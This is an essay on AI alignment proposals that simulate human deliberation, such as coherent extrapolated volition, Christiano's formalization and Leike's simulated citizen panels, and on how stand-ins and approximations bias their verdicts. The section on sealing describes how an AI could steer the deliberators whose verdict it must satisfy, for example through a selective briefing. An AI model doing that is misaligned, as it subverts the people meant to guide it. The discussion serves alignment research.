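# How approximations can bias simulated human deliberation

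## Why a simulated deliberation has to be approximated

A simulated human deliberation is a calculation that stands in for people thinking a question through and reaching a conclusion. The idea matters most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people would want. Nobody has written a list of what people value that a powerful machine could safely pursue, and people disagree about what the list should include. Some researchers have therefore proposed telling the machine to work out what people would conclude if they thought long and carefully under good conditions, and to act on that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying an AI's values directly.

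The *verdict* of such a deliberation is the conclusion it reaches, on which others then act. The *reference deliberation* is the one that the simulation should reproduce, whether by real people or by idealized ones. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines the value U(w) of a possible world w as how good a person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then take the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a. Nobody has been through this reflection, so its outcome has to be calculated or guessed.

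### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version comes from the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and chooses that box, but it is in box B. Yet in a sense he wants box B, because he wants the diamond and would ask for B if he knew where it was. Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*.

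An AI that served volitions would have to extrapolate what people would want if certain things about them changed. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky asked what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The last condition brings deliberation into the definition. People form their views partly by dealing with one another, so he did not want a model of each person deciding alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, demands more knowledge and speed, supposing that people know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can. The target includes only what most people would predictably agree on after this extrapolation.

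Yudkowsky did not specify how to do the extrapolation. The AI starts with knowledge about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain state or only an approximate model of his mind. It adds what it knows about the world, does "something complicated", and produces an account of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky called the complicated part the dynamic, and warned that the name guarantees nothing. He joked that someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call that a volition-extrapolating dynamic too. A process can have the right label and the right form of output even if its results depend very little on Fred.

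Yudkowsky did include a safeguard. An extrapolated wish may be unpredictable, intractable or random, which he called spread, or it may contradict itself, which he called muddle. It may also be so far removed from the present person that they would not understand it even after an explanation. These problems weaken the case for doing something much faster than they weaken a warning not to do it. When spread and muddle are too great, the young AI he had in mind either leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself or shuts down, instead of guessing.

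### A person with an unlimited computer

Eight years later, the computer scientist Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal precisely enough that people could find fault with it in detail. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed to give the first precise specification, to his knowledge, of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

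The construction starts with detailed data about one person's brain, such as brain scans, and uses it to define a mathematical model that responds as the person would. It then defines a hypothetical environment in which the modelled person has an idealized computer with unlimited memory and running time. The person can stay as long as they like and use the computer to make the place comfortable, create colleagues (copies of themselves or emulations of other people), and run any simulations that would help them decide what is good. When they finish, they return an output that determines the utility U, which the AI in the real world must try to make large. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly.

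Readers immediately objected that someone locked in a box for the rest of their life to settle an obvious moral question might fall ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that anyone with unlimited computing power would begin by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to work with. The early choices would then matter a great deal, since one person would have to design a society, keep it productive and stop everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Christiano also conceded that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

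Another critique, the post *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, recommends using neuroscience to find out how humans make choices, idealizing that procedure by its own standards, and giving the result to the AI. This would remove the need for simulated people, but it would still require a model of how people decide, and that model could be wrong.

### Sealing

If the AI could influence the people whose verdict it has to satisfy, steering them towards a verdict that is easy to satisfy would be an easier way to succeed than serving them well. A selective briefing might be enough. The AI could even influence them without sending a message. If the people inside calculate how the AI outside would behave, and adjust their output accordingly, the AI can choose its behaviour with that calculation in mind. Proposers therefore want a *sealed deliberation*, one that the AI acting on its verdict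 cannot influence. In the discussion that followed Christiano's post, one participant described this as the reverse of the usual problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box. The program that contains the people should take no input, should not run the outer AI inside itself, and should hand over its result blindly.

Christiano's own view was less strict. He thought the people inside the simulation might eventually want to simulate the outer AI and watch it reason, since this would let them control it in detail. On that view, the seal is an early precaution that the deliberators may drop once they understand enough.

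Even a perfect seal controls only what passes in and out of the room. The people inside are hypothetical, so a real machine has to use a model of them to estimate what they would conclude. In Christiano's design, the AI that will act on the estimate also produces it. A poor model of the deliberators can change the verdict even if nobody has tampered with them or spoken to them, and the seal does not stop whoever picked the model from influencing the verdict this way.

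### Why exact computation is out of reach

No physical machine could carry out Christiano's deliberation as he defined it. The person inside must be free to run programs that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, so he rejected any rule that would halt a program after a fixed number of steps. Yudkowsky's version covers all of humanity, though it includes no infinite computer. He thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict, but no more so than one person's volition. What a person will want tomorrow may depend on quantum chance, on facts that are settled but unknown, or on calculations too long to finish.

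Defenders argued in 2012 that an AI instructed to follow whatever program X would output does not have to run X. It only has to reason about what X would probably output. Mathematicians routinely do the same. Nobody can count the primes below 2^(2^100), but the prime number theorem describes how primes thin out among large numbers. It implies that roughly one number in 9 × 10^29 in that range is prime, with a relative error of only about one part in 10^30.

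That estimate is trustworthy because a theorem bounds its error, but no such theorem exists for a person who thinks for centuries. A definition can also be exact and still give an AI nothing to reason from, as one critic showed with a thought experiment. The critic replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the original, and had the definition begin by searching all possible data for the set that matches. The goal is mathematically the same, but an AI that cannot break the hash learns nothing from the definition about the person, not even that they would object to torture.

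Real brain data are less opaque than a hash, but the two sides disagreed about how much less. Christiano had suggested that an AI unable to model people from the data could use the models that people already have of one another, or ask people directly. The critic doubted that an early AI would have the computing power to form a usable model from brain scans, and did not see how anyone could pose the question when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. Another worry was that an AI that found the output hard to estimate might use enormous resources trying, before it had learned anything about what it should protect.

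I think the defenders were right that running the program is unnecessary, but the alternative is an approximation, and it is far from obvious what makes an approximate prediction of a deliberation valid.

### Three kinds of stand-in

A *stand-in* is whatever replaces the people in a simulated deliberation. The three kinds are brain emulations, predictors trained on human judgements, and language models that play the participants.

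A brain emulation copies a particular brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes the technique as replicating a human brain in great detail. Christiano's definition calls for this technique, which should give the closest match because the copy's reasoning should have the same causes as the original's. It also requires the most resources. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and a successful project would still have to run the copy for as long as the deliberation lasts. An emulation also leaves out whatever its makers judge irrelevant, which may include most of the body and the surroundings in which the person normally thinks.

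To build a trained predictor, researchers collect questions together with the judgements people gave, and train a model to produce the judgement from the question, without copying anyone's brain. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues did something close to this at the AI company DeepMind in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They collected preferences from people in different demographic groups, trained a language model on them, and combined the results with several social welfare functions, which are rules for turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Collecting the judgements is the main expense, and each new question after that costs little. But the deliberation itself is missing, since a predictor can give a verdict without anything that corresponds to people arguing or changing their minds. Its examples also come from people who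 thought for minutes or hours, and nobody has examples of what people conclude after a century.

A language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue it plausibly, can play each participant. The builder gives each copy a *persona*, a description of a person, and lets the copies talk. This needs no brain scan, and anyone with access to a chatbot can try a crude version with a single prompt. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) that a reasonably representative panel of real citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run. He also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage, so one dollar would buy a deliberation lasting tens of hours. Such a simulation doesn't represent particular people unless someone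 supplies information about them. Where a persona gives little detail, the model falls back on its *training distribution*, the text and examples it learned from, including their stereotypes.

### Leike's proposal

In March 2023, Leike proposed a plan based on deliberative democracy in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In deliberative democracy, a small, randomly selected group of citizens (a mini-public) studies a question, discusses it and decides. Leike was concerned with the enormous number of small value judgements that an AI system has to make, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a certain joke. Real mini-publics could write a chatbot's general rules, but they could not rule on millions of individual cases, or do so within minutes. The plan has four steps.

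1. Collect value questions, for instance from chatbot conversations that touch on politically sensitive subjects or fall into the grey areas of a content policy. Purely intellectual tasks such as mathematics stay out.
2. Hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record them. AI assistants prepare a neutral briefing and answer factual questions, so that the people can concentrate on the values. Each participant also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics, firm moral views and formative experiences.
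3. Fine-tune a language model on the recordings, which means training an existing model further, so that it imitates each participant given that participant's background text.
4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine the results into an answer.

Leike asked for a page of life history because people with the same demographic profile often disagree. He was less sure how to tell whether step 3 had worked. The usual training score mostly measures whether the model reproduces a participant's choice of words, which hardly matters. Participants could rate how well the model represents them. The measure closest to what he cared about was whether simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones, but it is also the most expensive because it requires convening real panels.

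He pictured a button beside each ChatGPT answer that a user could press to dispute it. This would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read and join. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers. People would still make the important decisions. He described the simulation as a much cheaper approximation of democratic institutions that should not replace them.

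Leike also saw the plan as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, though it omits a central part of Yudkowsky's idea, which is that the extrapolated people learn and grow. Leike's simulated people are meant to represent what humanity values now, so someone has to repeat the recordings when real people change their minds. Moral progress would then be no faster than it is among humans, which he considered a drawback.

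The post openly lists many weaknesses in the approach. The few people who take part in the recordings have far more influence on the results than everyone else. Pre-trained models carry harmful stereotypes that further training may reduce but not easily remove. Simulating somebody who learns about a new subject and changes their mind was also technically hard in 2023. Leike expected larger models and more data to reduce the risk of unfaithful modelling, but he thought performance might always suffer on very unusual views and on questions unlike those in the recordings.

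*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) appeared within the year. It drew on a seven-month series of discussions that began in the same month as Leike's post. At least four people whom Leike had thanked for their comments took part, including Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper. This overlap shows shared interests, but not that one project grew out of the other.

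Several settings in Leike's plan can change the outcome even if the arguments stay the same. A simple vote tends to override a minority that feels strongly. Quadratic voting gives that minority more say by letting people put more weight on the issues they care about most. A builder could also make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than the real ones, though Leike noted that this would make them less faithful. He did propose rerunning panels with different members to see how much the result changed.

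Emulations involve the same sort of choices, but they are easier to mistake for engineering. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry is part of what makes people feel for others, which is a reason to include it. An engineer who chooses between these options makes a moral decision, which the project's documentation will probably present as a technical one. Yudkowsky's brake might not catch the problem either, because it responds to unpredictability, and a stand-in that biases every run in the same direction can look perfectly predictable. The choice of stand-in might therefore decide the verdict without anyone noticing.

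## Fidelity, noise and bias

A critic who claims that an approximation has distorted a verdict needs some idea of the undistorted verdict and a standard for how close is close enough. Engineers and philosophers of science have the same problem with computer simulations of storms, rivers and weapons, and many of them judge a simulation by how well it suits its intended use.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) distinguishes two checks. Verification establishes whether a program matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". A statement of that use has to name the class of problems, the way people will apply the simulation and the kind of output they want. Validators compare the simulation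 with a *referent*, a codified body of knowledge about the thing it represents. The referent for a missile could include records of test firings, but no such records exist for a deliberation that lasts for centuries.

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker develops the idea in *Model Evaluation* (2020). A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, forecasters may use a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, to predict whether the water at particular places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate if they nearly always predict this correctly under their usual working conditions. This depends on the forecasters, their method and the circumstances as well as on the model's likeness to the real sea. A very accurate model can fail because its equations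 are too complex for its users to draw an explanation from them, and one with large errors can succeed because the errors cancel.

The *fidelity* of a stand-in in a simulated deliberation is how closely it matches the people it replaces, in a stated respect and for a stated purpose. The definition includes the purpose because no stand-in can match a person in every respect, and which respects matter depends on what the verdict is for. A stand-in that produces most of the arguments real citizens would raise may be good enough for preparing a briefing but useless for predicting which side the citizens would take. Some engineers use "fidelity" for resemblance alone and call suitability for a purpose "validity".

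Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. Their language-model agents did not reproduce the opinions of a real public, but the researchers thought that such agents might still help people see the range of arguments on a question. They had no benchmark for testing that use. Parker also recommends turning to a less demanding purpose when nobody can show that a model is adequate for a more demanding one. For example, climate scientists who cannot show that a model predicts within a set margin of error can still ask whether it reveals what might happen.

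Predicting what people would conclude after centuries of thought is a very demanding purpose, and nobody can test a stand-in for it directly. When a model covers situations that never occur, scientists have to test it on other cases and judge how far the results carry over. Climate projections for several emission scenarios have this problem, because at most one scenario will come true. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor. If the terrain around the reactor is complicated, the model's success with other materials over simple terrain is weak evidence. Success with deliberations that last an afternoon is similarly limited evidence about much longer ones.

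### One person's answers and a group's verdict

Simulated and real people are easiest to compare on questions they answer alone. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such comparisons between language models and people. In one of them, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people in depth, built an agent from each interview, and gave the agents and the people the same survey. People do not repeat all of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers compared each agent's accuracy with how consistently the person repeated their own answers. The agents were 85% as accurate as the people were. For example, if somebody repeated 80% of their answers, an agent at that level would match 68% of that person's original answers.

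A high score of this kind is weak evidence that a simulation will reproduce a long group discussion. Suppose nine people start out six to three in favour of a proposal, and their nine stand-ins match every vote. One of the three real opponents knows about a problem that the others have overlooked, and after an hour of discussion the real panel rejects the proposal. That opponent's stand-in never mentions the problem, so the simulated panel accepts the proposal even though every starting vote was correct. Errors can also cancel. If the stand-ins for two people swap votes, both votes are wrong but the count is unchanged.

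Hullman and colleagues give a statistical reason why accurate answers can add up to an inaccurate result. Suppose researchers use a model to estimate how much more one party's supporters give to charity than the other's. The model's errors may average zero overall, but if it overstates donations by two dollars for one party and understates them by two dollars for the other, the estimated difference is off by four dollars. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels agreed with human labels in 90% of cases. An analysis using the model's labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A group's verdict is also calculated from many contributions, so small errors in them can matter a great deal if they are systematically related to the question the group is trying to settle.

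Jang and colleagues therefore treat two requirements separately. The agents should reproduce the population's distribution of opinions, and they should respond to one another, so that the exchange affects their conclusions. A simulation can meet either requirement without the other. The researchers also compared simulated panels with a real panel that met in South Korea in 2017 to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The real panel favoured resuming, while the simulated panels of all six language models ended with a majority for halting.

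Starting opinions also affect how well models simulate people changing their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that, for some models, simulated changes of opinion showed no statistically significant difference from those of matched people, but only when the models started from realistic opinions. The match worsened steadily as the starting opinions moved away from the human ones. Accurate starting answers may therefore be necessary for a faithful discussion, but they are not sufficient. This is a reason to prefer Leike's most expensive test, which compares the decisions of whole panels.

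### Bias, noise and the number of runs

Suppose that the verdict is a number, such as the share of a panel that supports a proposal after discussion. Let R be the verdict of the reference deliberation and V the verdict of one simulated run. Then

V = R + b + e

where b is the same in every run, and e varies from run to run and averages zero. The *bias* is b, an error that leans one way and survives averaging. The *noise* is e, an error with no preferred direction.

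Averaging independent runs reduces noise, because runs that come out too high partly cancel those that come out too low, but it leaves bias unchanged. If each run has bias b and noise with standard deviation s, the average of n runs has bias b and noise with standard deviation s/√n, so its expected squared error is b² + s²/n. For example, if the bias is 3 points and the standard deviation is 20 points, the noise in a single run is much larger than the bias. After 45 runs the two are about equal, and after 4,500 runs the noise is down to 0.3 points while the bias is still 3.

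An error counts as bias or as noise depending on what the builder changes between runs. If the builder reruns one language model with new random numbers, the model's general tendencies are present in every run, so they are part of b. If the builder uses twenty models whose tendencies point in different directions, most of that error becomes noise and averages out. The order of the options in a prompt can be treated similarly. Earlier research had found that language models' answers depend on the labels and order of the options, so Jang and colleagues removed the labels and randomized the order. A model may still prefer whichever option it reads first, but with a random order the preference helps each option equally often. Varying a feature between runs reduces bias only if somebody has thought to vary that feature, and using twenty models achieves little if they all learned from similar text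 and lean the same way.

Majority voting makes a small bias much more serious. Suppose that real people divide exactly evenly between two options, A and B, and that each stand-in votes for A with a probability of 0.53, independently of the others. The bias is 3 points. If someone drew a panel with an odd number of members from the real population, A would win half the time, however large the panel was. The simulated panel gives a different result, which follows from the binomial distribution:

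| Number of stand-ins | Chance that A wins | Typical noise in A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 58% | 15 points |
| 101 | 73% | 5 points |
| 1,001 | 97% | 1.6 points |
| 10,001 | all but about one in a billion | 0.5 points |

The expected error in A's share is 3 points in every row. But majority rule keeps only the winner, and as the noise shrinks, the side the stand-ins lean towards wins more often. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, uses the same arithmetic to show that if each juror is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a very large jury is almost certain to be right. In this example, though, the lean has nothing to do with being right. A builder who uses ten times as many stand-ins gets the same bias with less noise to obscure it, and might well trust the verdict more because the results are consistent. Publishing the share as well as the winner would help,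 because readers could see that a 53 to 47 result was close.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, describe the same problem in estimating a survey result. In their worked example, 40% of real people would give a certain answer, but the simulated respondents give it 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated respondents, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it excludes the true figure. This bias can also reverse a majority vote. If 101 such respondents voted independently, there is about a 98% chance that most of them would choose the answer that most real people reject.

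The exact percentages do not apply to stand-ins that talk to one another, because their votes are no longer independent. A panel of 1,001 whose members copy each other behaves more like a small panel, so the winner is less certain. Discussion may also make the original lean grow or fade.

### When a bias is hidden

A bias is *hidden* when the written specification of the simulation does not contain it, a reader cannot see it in the transcript, and nobody chose its direction. For example, simulated citizens might give way slightly more often to arguments about cost than to arguments about fairness. The specification calls for six citizens and three rounds of discussion and does not mention cost or fairness. In the transcripts, each concession looks like a reasonable response to a good point. Nobody running the simulation wanted cheaper policies to win, but over a few hundred questions those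 policies win more often than they would among real people.

Verification, as the Defense Department defines it, would not find this problem, because the program does exactly what its developers specified. Reading the discussions would not help much either. When Jang and colleagues had language models rate simulated debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good, controls in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns scored at least as well on all three. A reader also cannot rely on the reasons a stand-in gives for its answer. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' explanations left out features of the question that had systematically affected the answers.

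A slanted question is a different fault from a hidden bias. If a city asks its panel whether it should waste public money on a stadium, anyone who reads the question can see the slant, and real people would be exposed to it too. If the reference deliberation uses the same wording, both R and V shift, and the difference between them may be zero even though both verdicts are unfair. Rewriting the question fixes the slant, but a hidden bias would remain even with the most neutral wording available.

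Deliberate manipulation differs from hidden bias in that somebody chose the direction. An employee might write the personas so that everyone who opposes a policy sounds confused. This may be just as hard to see from outside and may have the same effect on the verdict, but a person with a motive made the decision, which can leave evidence, and that person can be held responsible. Nobody chooses a hidden bias, so the builders can truthfully say they did not favour either side even when the system does. Once a builder has measured the bias and released the system anyway, the builder has accepted its direction, and the bias is no longer hidden from everyone.

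### Exact copies, missing dissent and idealized people

Any statement about bias needs a named reference. Suppose engineers make a perfect copy of a judge who has not slept for two days and ask it about criminal sentences. If the reference is the judge as she was when they copied her, the bias is zero. If the reference is the judge after a good night's rest, the bias is whatever difference the tiredness makes, and using a thousand copies would not reduce it because they are all equally tired.

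Prejudice is a harder case because a faithful copy of a prejudiced person is prejudiced, and removing the prejudice makes the copy less faithful. A builder may be right to remove it, but has to justify this on moral grounds, by arguing whose judgement should count and what condition they should be in when they judge.

Stand-ins can also match a population's average opinion but lose its disagreement. If half of a population rates a plan 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, stand-ins that all rate it 5 match the average. But they have nothing to argue about, and a verdict that depends on how many people strongly object to the plan will be badly wrong. Language models tend to understate disagreement. Hullman and colleagues list several comparisons in which simulated answers varied less than people's. In the Korean study, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked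 the same pair of options nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. More runs cannot restore dissent that is missing from every run. Researchers will miss this bias in the spread of opinion if they measure fidelity only by the average.

Many proposals deliberately change the people they simulate or their circumstances. Yudkowsky's added knowledge and speed and Christiano's unlimited computer are *idealizations*, changes meant to make the verdict more worth following. An *approximation* is a change that the builder accepts because the exact version is impractical or impossible. One test is whether the builder would undo the change if that were easy. Simulating a citizen from a one-page life history is an approximation because the builder would rather use the whole life, while removing the citizen's hunger is an idealization because the builder would not want to put it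 back.

The gap between the stand-ins' verdict and real people's verdict is the sum of two differences, one between real people and idealized people, and one between idealized people and the stand-ins. Only the second is bias. Suppose that 40% of real people support a policy and 55% would support it after ideal reflection. Stand-ins at 55% would have no bias despite differing from real people by 15 points, while stand-ins at 40% would match real people exactly and have a bias of 15 points. Training stand-ins to match what people say now would therefore make the simulation look accurate without reducing the bias.

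Jang and colleagues make a related distinction between judging a simulated deliberation against an ideal of balanced, inclusive and reasoned discussion and judging it by how closely it resembles real deliberation. Both standards are legitimate, but a builder who switches between them can excuse almost any result. If the simulated citizens agree with the real ones, the builder can claim fidelity, and if they disagree, the builder can say the simulated citizens were calmer and better informed. To prevent this, the builder would have to state in advance which departures from real people are intended and what effect each should have. That is feasible for making up lost sleep or correcting a false factual belief, but nobody knows what effect a century of reflection should have.

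### Whether there is a verdict to get right

A more basic objection is that R does not exist. What people would conclude after a thousand years of thought may depend on the order in which they read the arguments, or on who they talked to first. More information does not obviously settle how much weight to give a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition. Different ways of idealizing people would give different answers. Choosing the best way takes a further value judgement, which cannot be left to the idealized people without first deciding how to idealize them. If no fact determines what they would conclude, then R has no value and a stand-in's bias, b, is undefined.

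The objection is weak for short deliberations among actual people. After a three-day session, 59.2% of the Korean panel members who chose a side wanted to resume building the reactors. A simulated panel with a majority for halting construction got the result wrong. But many of the proposals depend on far longer deliberations, where the objection is hard to dismiss.

One can weaken it by letting R be a range or a distribution, which leaves room for what Yudkowsky called spread. Suppose the reference deliberation would favour a proposal under half of the possible reading orders and oppose it under the other half. Neither verdict is then correct, but a stand-in whose runs favour the proposal 90% of the time is off by 40 percentage points. The right output would be that reflection does not settle the matter. Somebody still has to decide how much weight each reading order gets, and the objector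 can fairly say that no fact determines this either. Even without weights, a stand-in has gone wrong if it reaches a verdict that no reasonable order or idealization leads to, and a decision to torture people for amusement may be one such verdict.

An objector could define the verdict as whatever the simulation outputs. Elections and lotteries work this way. A lottery's result is not an estimate of anything, and people can accept it as fair because they agreed to the procedure. Bias in the sense of V − R would then be impossible. But the builders could no longer recommend the verdict because people would have reached it. Its authority would have to come from people's consent to be governed by this particular program, and nobody has asked for that consent. Under this definition, Yudkowsky's potted plant, with its decoded leaves, would be just as good a procedure if people agreed to it.

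A *verdict flip* is a change of verdict caused by a change of stand-in or settings rather than by a new reason. Suppose a simulated panel approves a policy with one language model and rejects it with another, given the same question, personas and evidence. If there is a fact about what people would conclude, at least one verdict is wrong. If there is no such fact, whoever chose the model has decided the question without giving a reason, and perhaps without knowing it. Either way, an AI that acts on the verdict is not acting on what people would conclude. The absence of flips is less informative, because two models trained on much the same text can share a bias.

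## Brain emulations and what they leave out

There is more reason to expect a brain emulation than any other stand-in to reach a person's conclusion for that person's reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results by whatever means, whereas an emulation reproduces the system's internal causes, at a chosen level of detail, and the results follow from them. Suppose a brain's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the sensory input. A simulation may use any rule that gives the right outputs within some tolerance, but an emulation has to use f itself or a rule that differs from f only in how it labels the states.

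The difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain shows up in unfamiliar situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Likewise, if a deliberation raises an argument that the person has never heard, the model will probably make up their response.

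### From a brain to a program

The usual plan for emulating a brain starts with *scanning*, which destroys the original. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes.

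In the next step, *reconstruction*, software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Some tissue is always lost, for instance where a knife damages the edges of a block. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest interpolating small gaps and filling large ones with generic neurons, aiming to keep the function of the whole network unchanged.

A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts, so modellers have to assign parameters. Electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that determines them. Some synapses are "silent", passing no signal until stimulation activates them, but they look the same as active ones under the microscope. Modellers therefore infer many of the values from cell type, gene activity or recordings of living tissue.

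Finally, a computer runs the model. It updates every neuron from moment to moment, while a simulated body and environment supply sensations and respond to movements.

Builders of a brain emulation need to know how each component responds to its neighbours, but they don't need a theory of how the whole brain thinks, which nobody has. They could therefore finish an emulation without knowing how a brain makes a moral judgement, and would have no independent account of moral judgement to check the emulation against.

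### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which a model could represent a brain. Each level from 4 to 10 adds something to the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
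| 4 | Firing neurons and changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages, currents and the state of chemical modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | The location of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
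| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Lower rows need far more computing power but less understanding, because the physics of molecules is better known than the functions of brain regions. The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants in an informal poll generally thought that levels 4 to 6 would be necessary. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first.

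Any choice of level assumes *scale separation*, which means that a system's larger-scale behaviour is insensitive to the details of what happens at much smaller scales of size, energy or time. A programmer can predict a computer's behaviour from its logic operations without tracking the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small scale as well. If brains have a cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, builders can replace everything below it with a summary, such as a few numbers for each synapse in place of its chemistry. If brains have no cut-off, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision, so small disturbances do sometimes change behaviour.

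How much detail an emulation can leave out depends on what it has to preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation of an individual as successful if its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. Suppose Alice's emulation has her memories, skills and sense of humour but is always slightly less moved by other people's pain than she is. It is still more like Alice than like anybody else, so it counts as successful, but it may vote differently from her on every question about welfare.

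They also suggest a softer standard for chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow until no copy can track the original exactly. The model's error then only has to be smaller than the brain's own noise, which makes the emulation practically indistinguishable from a course the original might have taken. This seems reasonable for an hour of conversation. But if a parameter is slightly too low, it reduces Alice's concern every time, so an error too small to notice in one judgement can add up to a noticeable bias over a thousand.

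### Omissions that could change a judgement

An emulated person might talk, remember and reason normally but reach different conclusions because the builders left something out. There is good evidence that most of the likely omissions affect how a brain works. Much less is known about which way they would bias a verdict, because nobody has emulated a person, so most of the directions given below are inferences.

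**Neuromodulators** are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of known ones at over 200 and thought that modelling all their interactions was probably crucial, because they affect mood, learning and perception. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found that models still mostly omitted them. A level 4 model does not represent them. If builders hold their effects constant, the emulated person may have a constant mood, and could follow an argument about a famine and agree with every step without becoming alarmed. Effects fixed at values typical of a calm afternoon would probably bias verdicts towards patience and away from emergency measures, while values typical of a sleepless night might do the opposite. The direction of the bias depends on a setting that an engineer may have chosen only because it kept the model stable.

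**Slow changes in connections** matter more as a deliberation gets longer. The small spines that carry many synapses can change within hours or days, though most stay stable for months. Over months, neurons also grow and retract whole branches. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that builders could probably ignore the birth of new neurons if an emulation only had to work faithfully for a few days, but that the remodelling of existing neurons was likely to be important for learning. An emulation without remodelling might converse well on the first day but never absorb what it heard. Its verdicts would then lean towards whatever the person believed at the time of the scan. If fast changes in synapses still worked, its verdicts could instead lean towards the most recent argument, because older ones would have left no lasting trace. There is good evidence that slow change matters to learning, but the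 two biases are only plausible.

**Hormones** reach the brain from the body, along with nutrients, salts and possibly immune signals. The roadmap rates this chemical environment as only "somewhat likely" to be necessary, and estimates that a model of it would be simple compared with the brain. Animal studies show that bodily state can change preferences without damaging abilities. Hungry fruit flies often choose cooler places than well-fed ones, and female flies become temporarily unreceptive after mating. A simulated person whose body is never hungry or stressed might underrate claims based on need. However, the fly studies are only weak evidence about how bodily state affects human views on matters such as famine relief.

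The rest of **the body** supplies sensation and movement. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that sensory or motor deprivation produces intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They also consider attaching a generic spinal cord to an emulated brain, but adapting might take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. A body that works but feels dull is more worrying than total deprivation, which would be easy to notice. The emulated person might stop caring about food, touch and exercise and recommend a future with little of them, or might just as easily miss them and overrate them. There is reasonable evidence that deprivation causes impairment, but none that a dull body would bias people in either direction.

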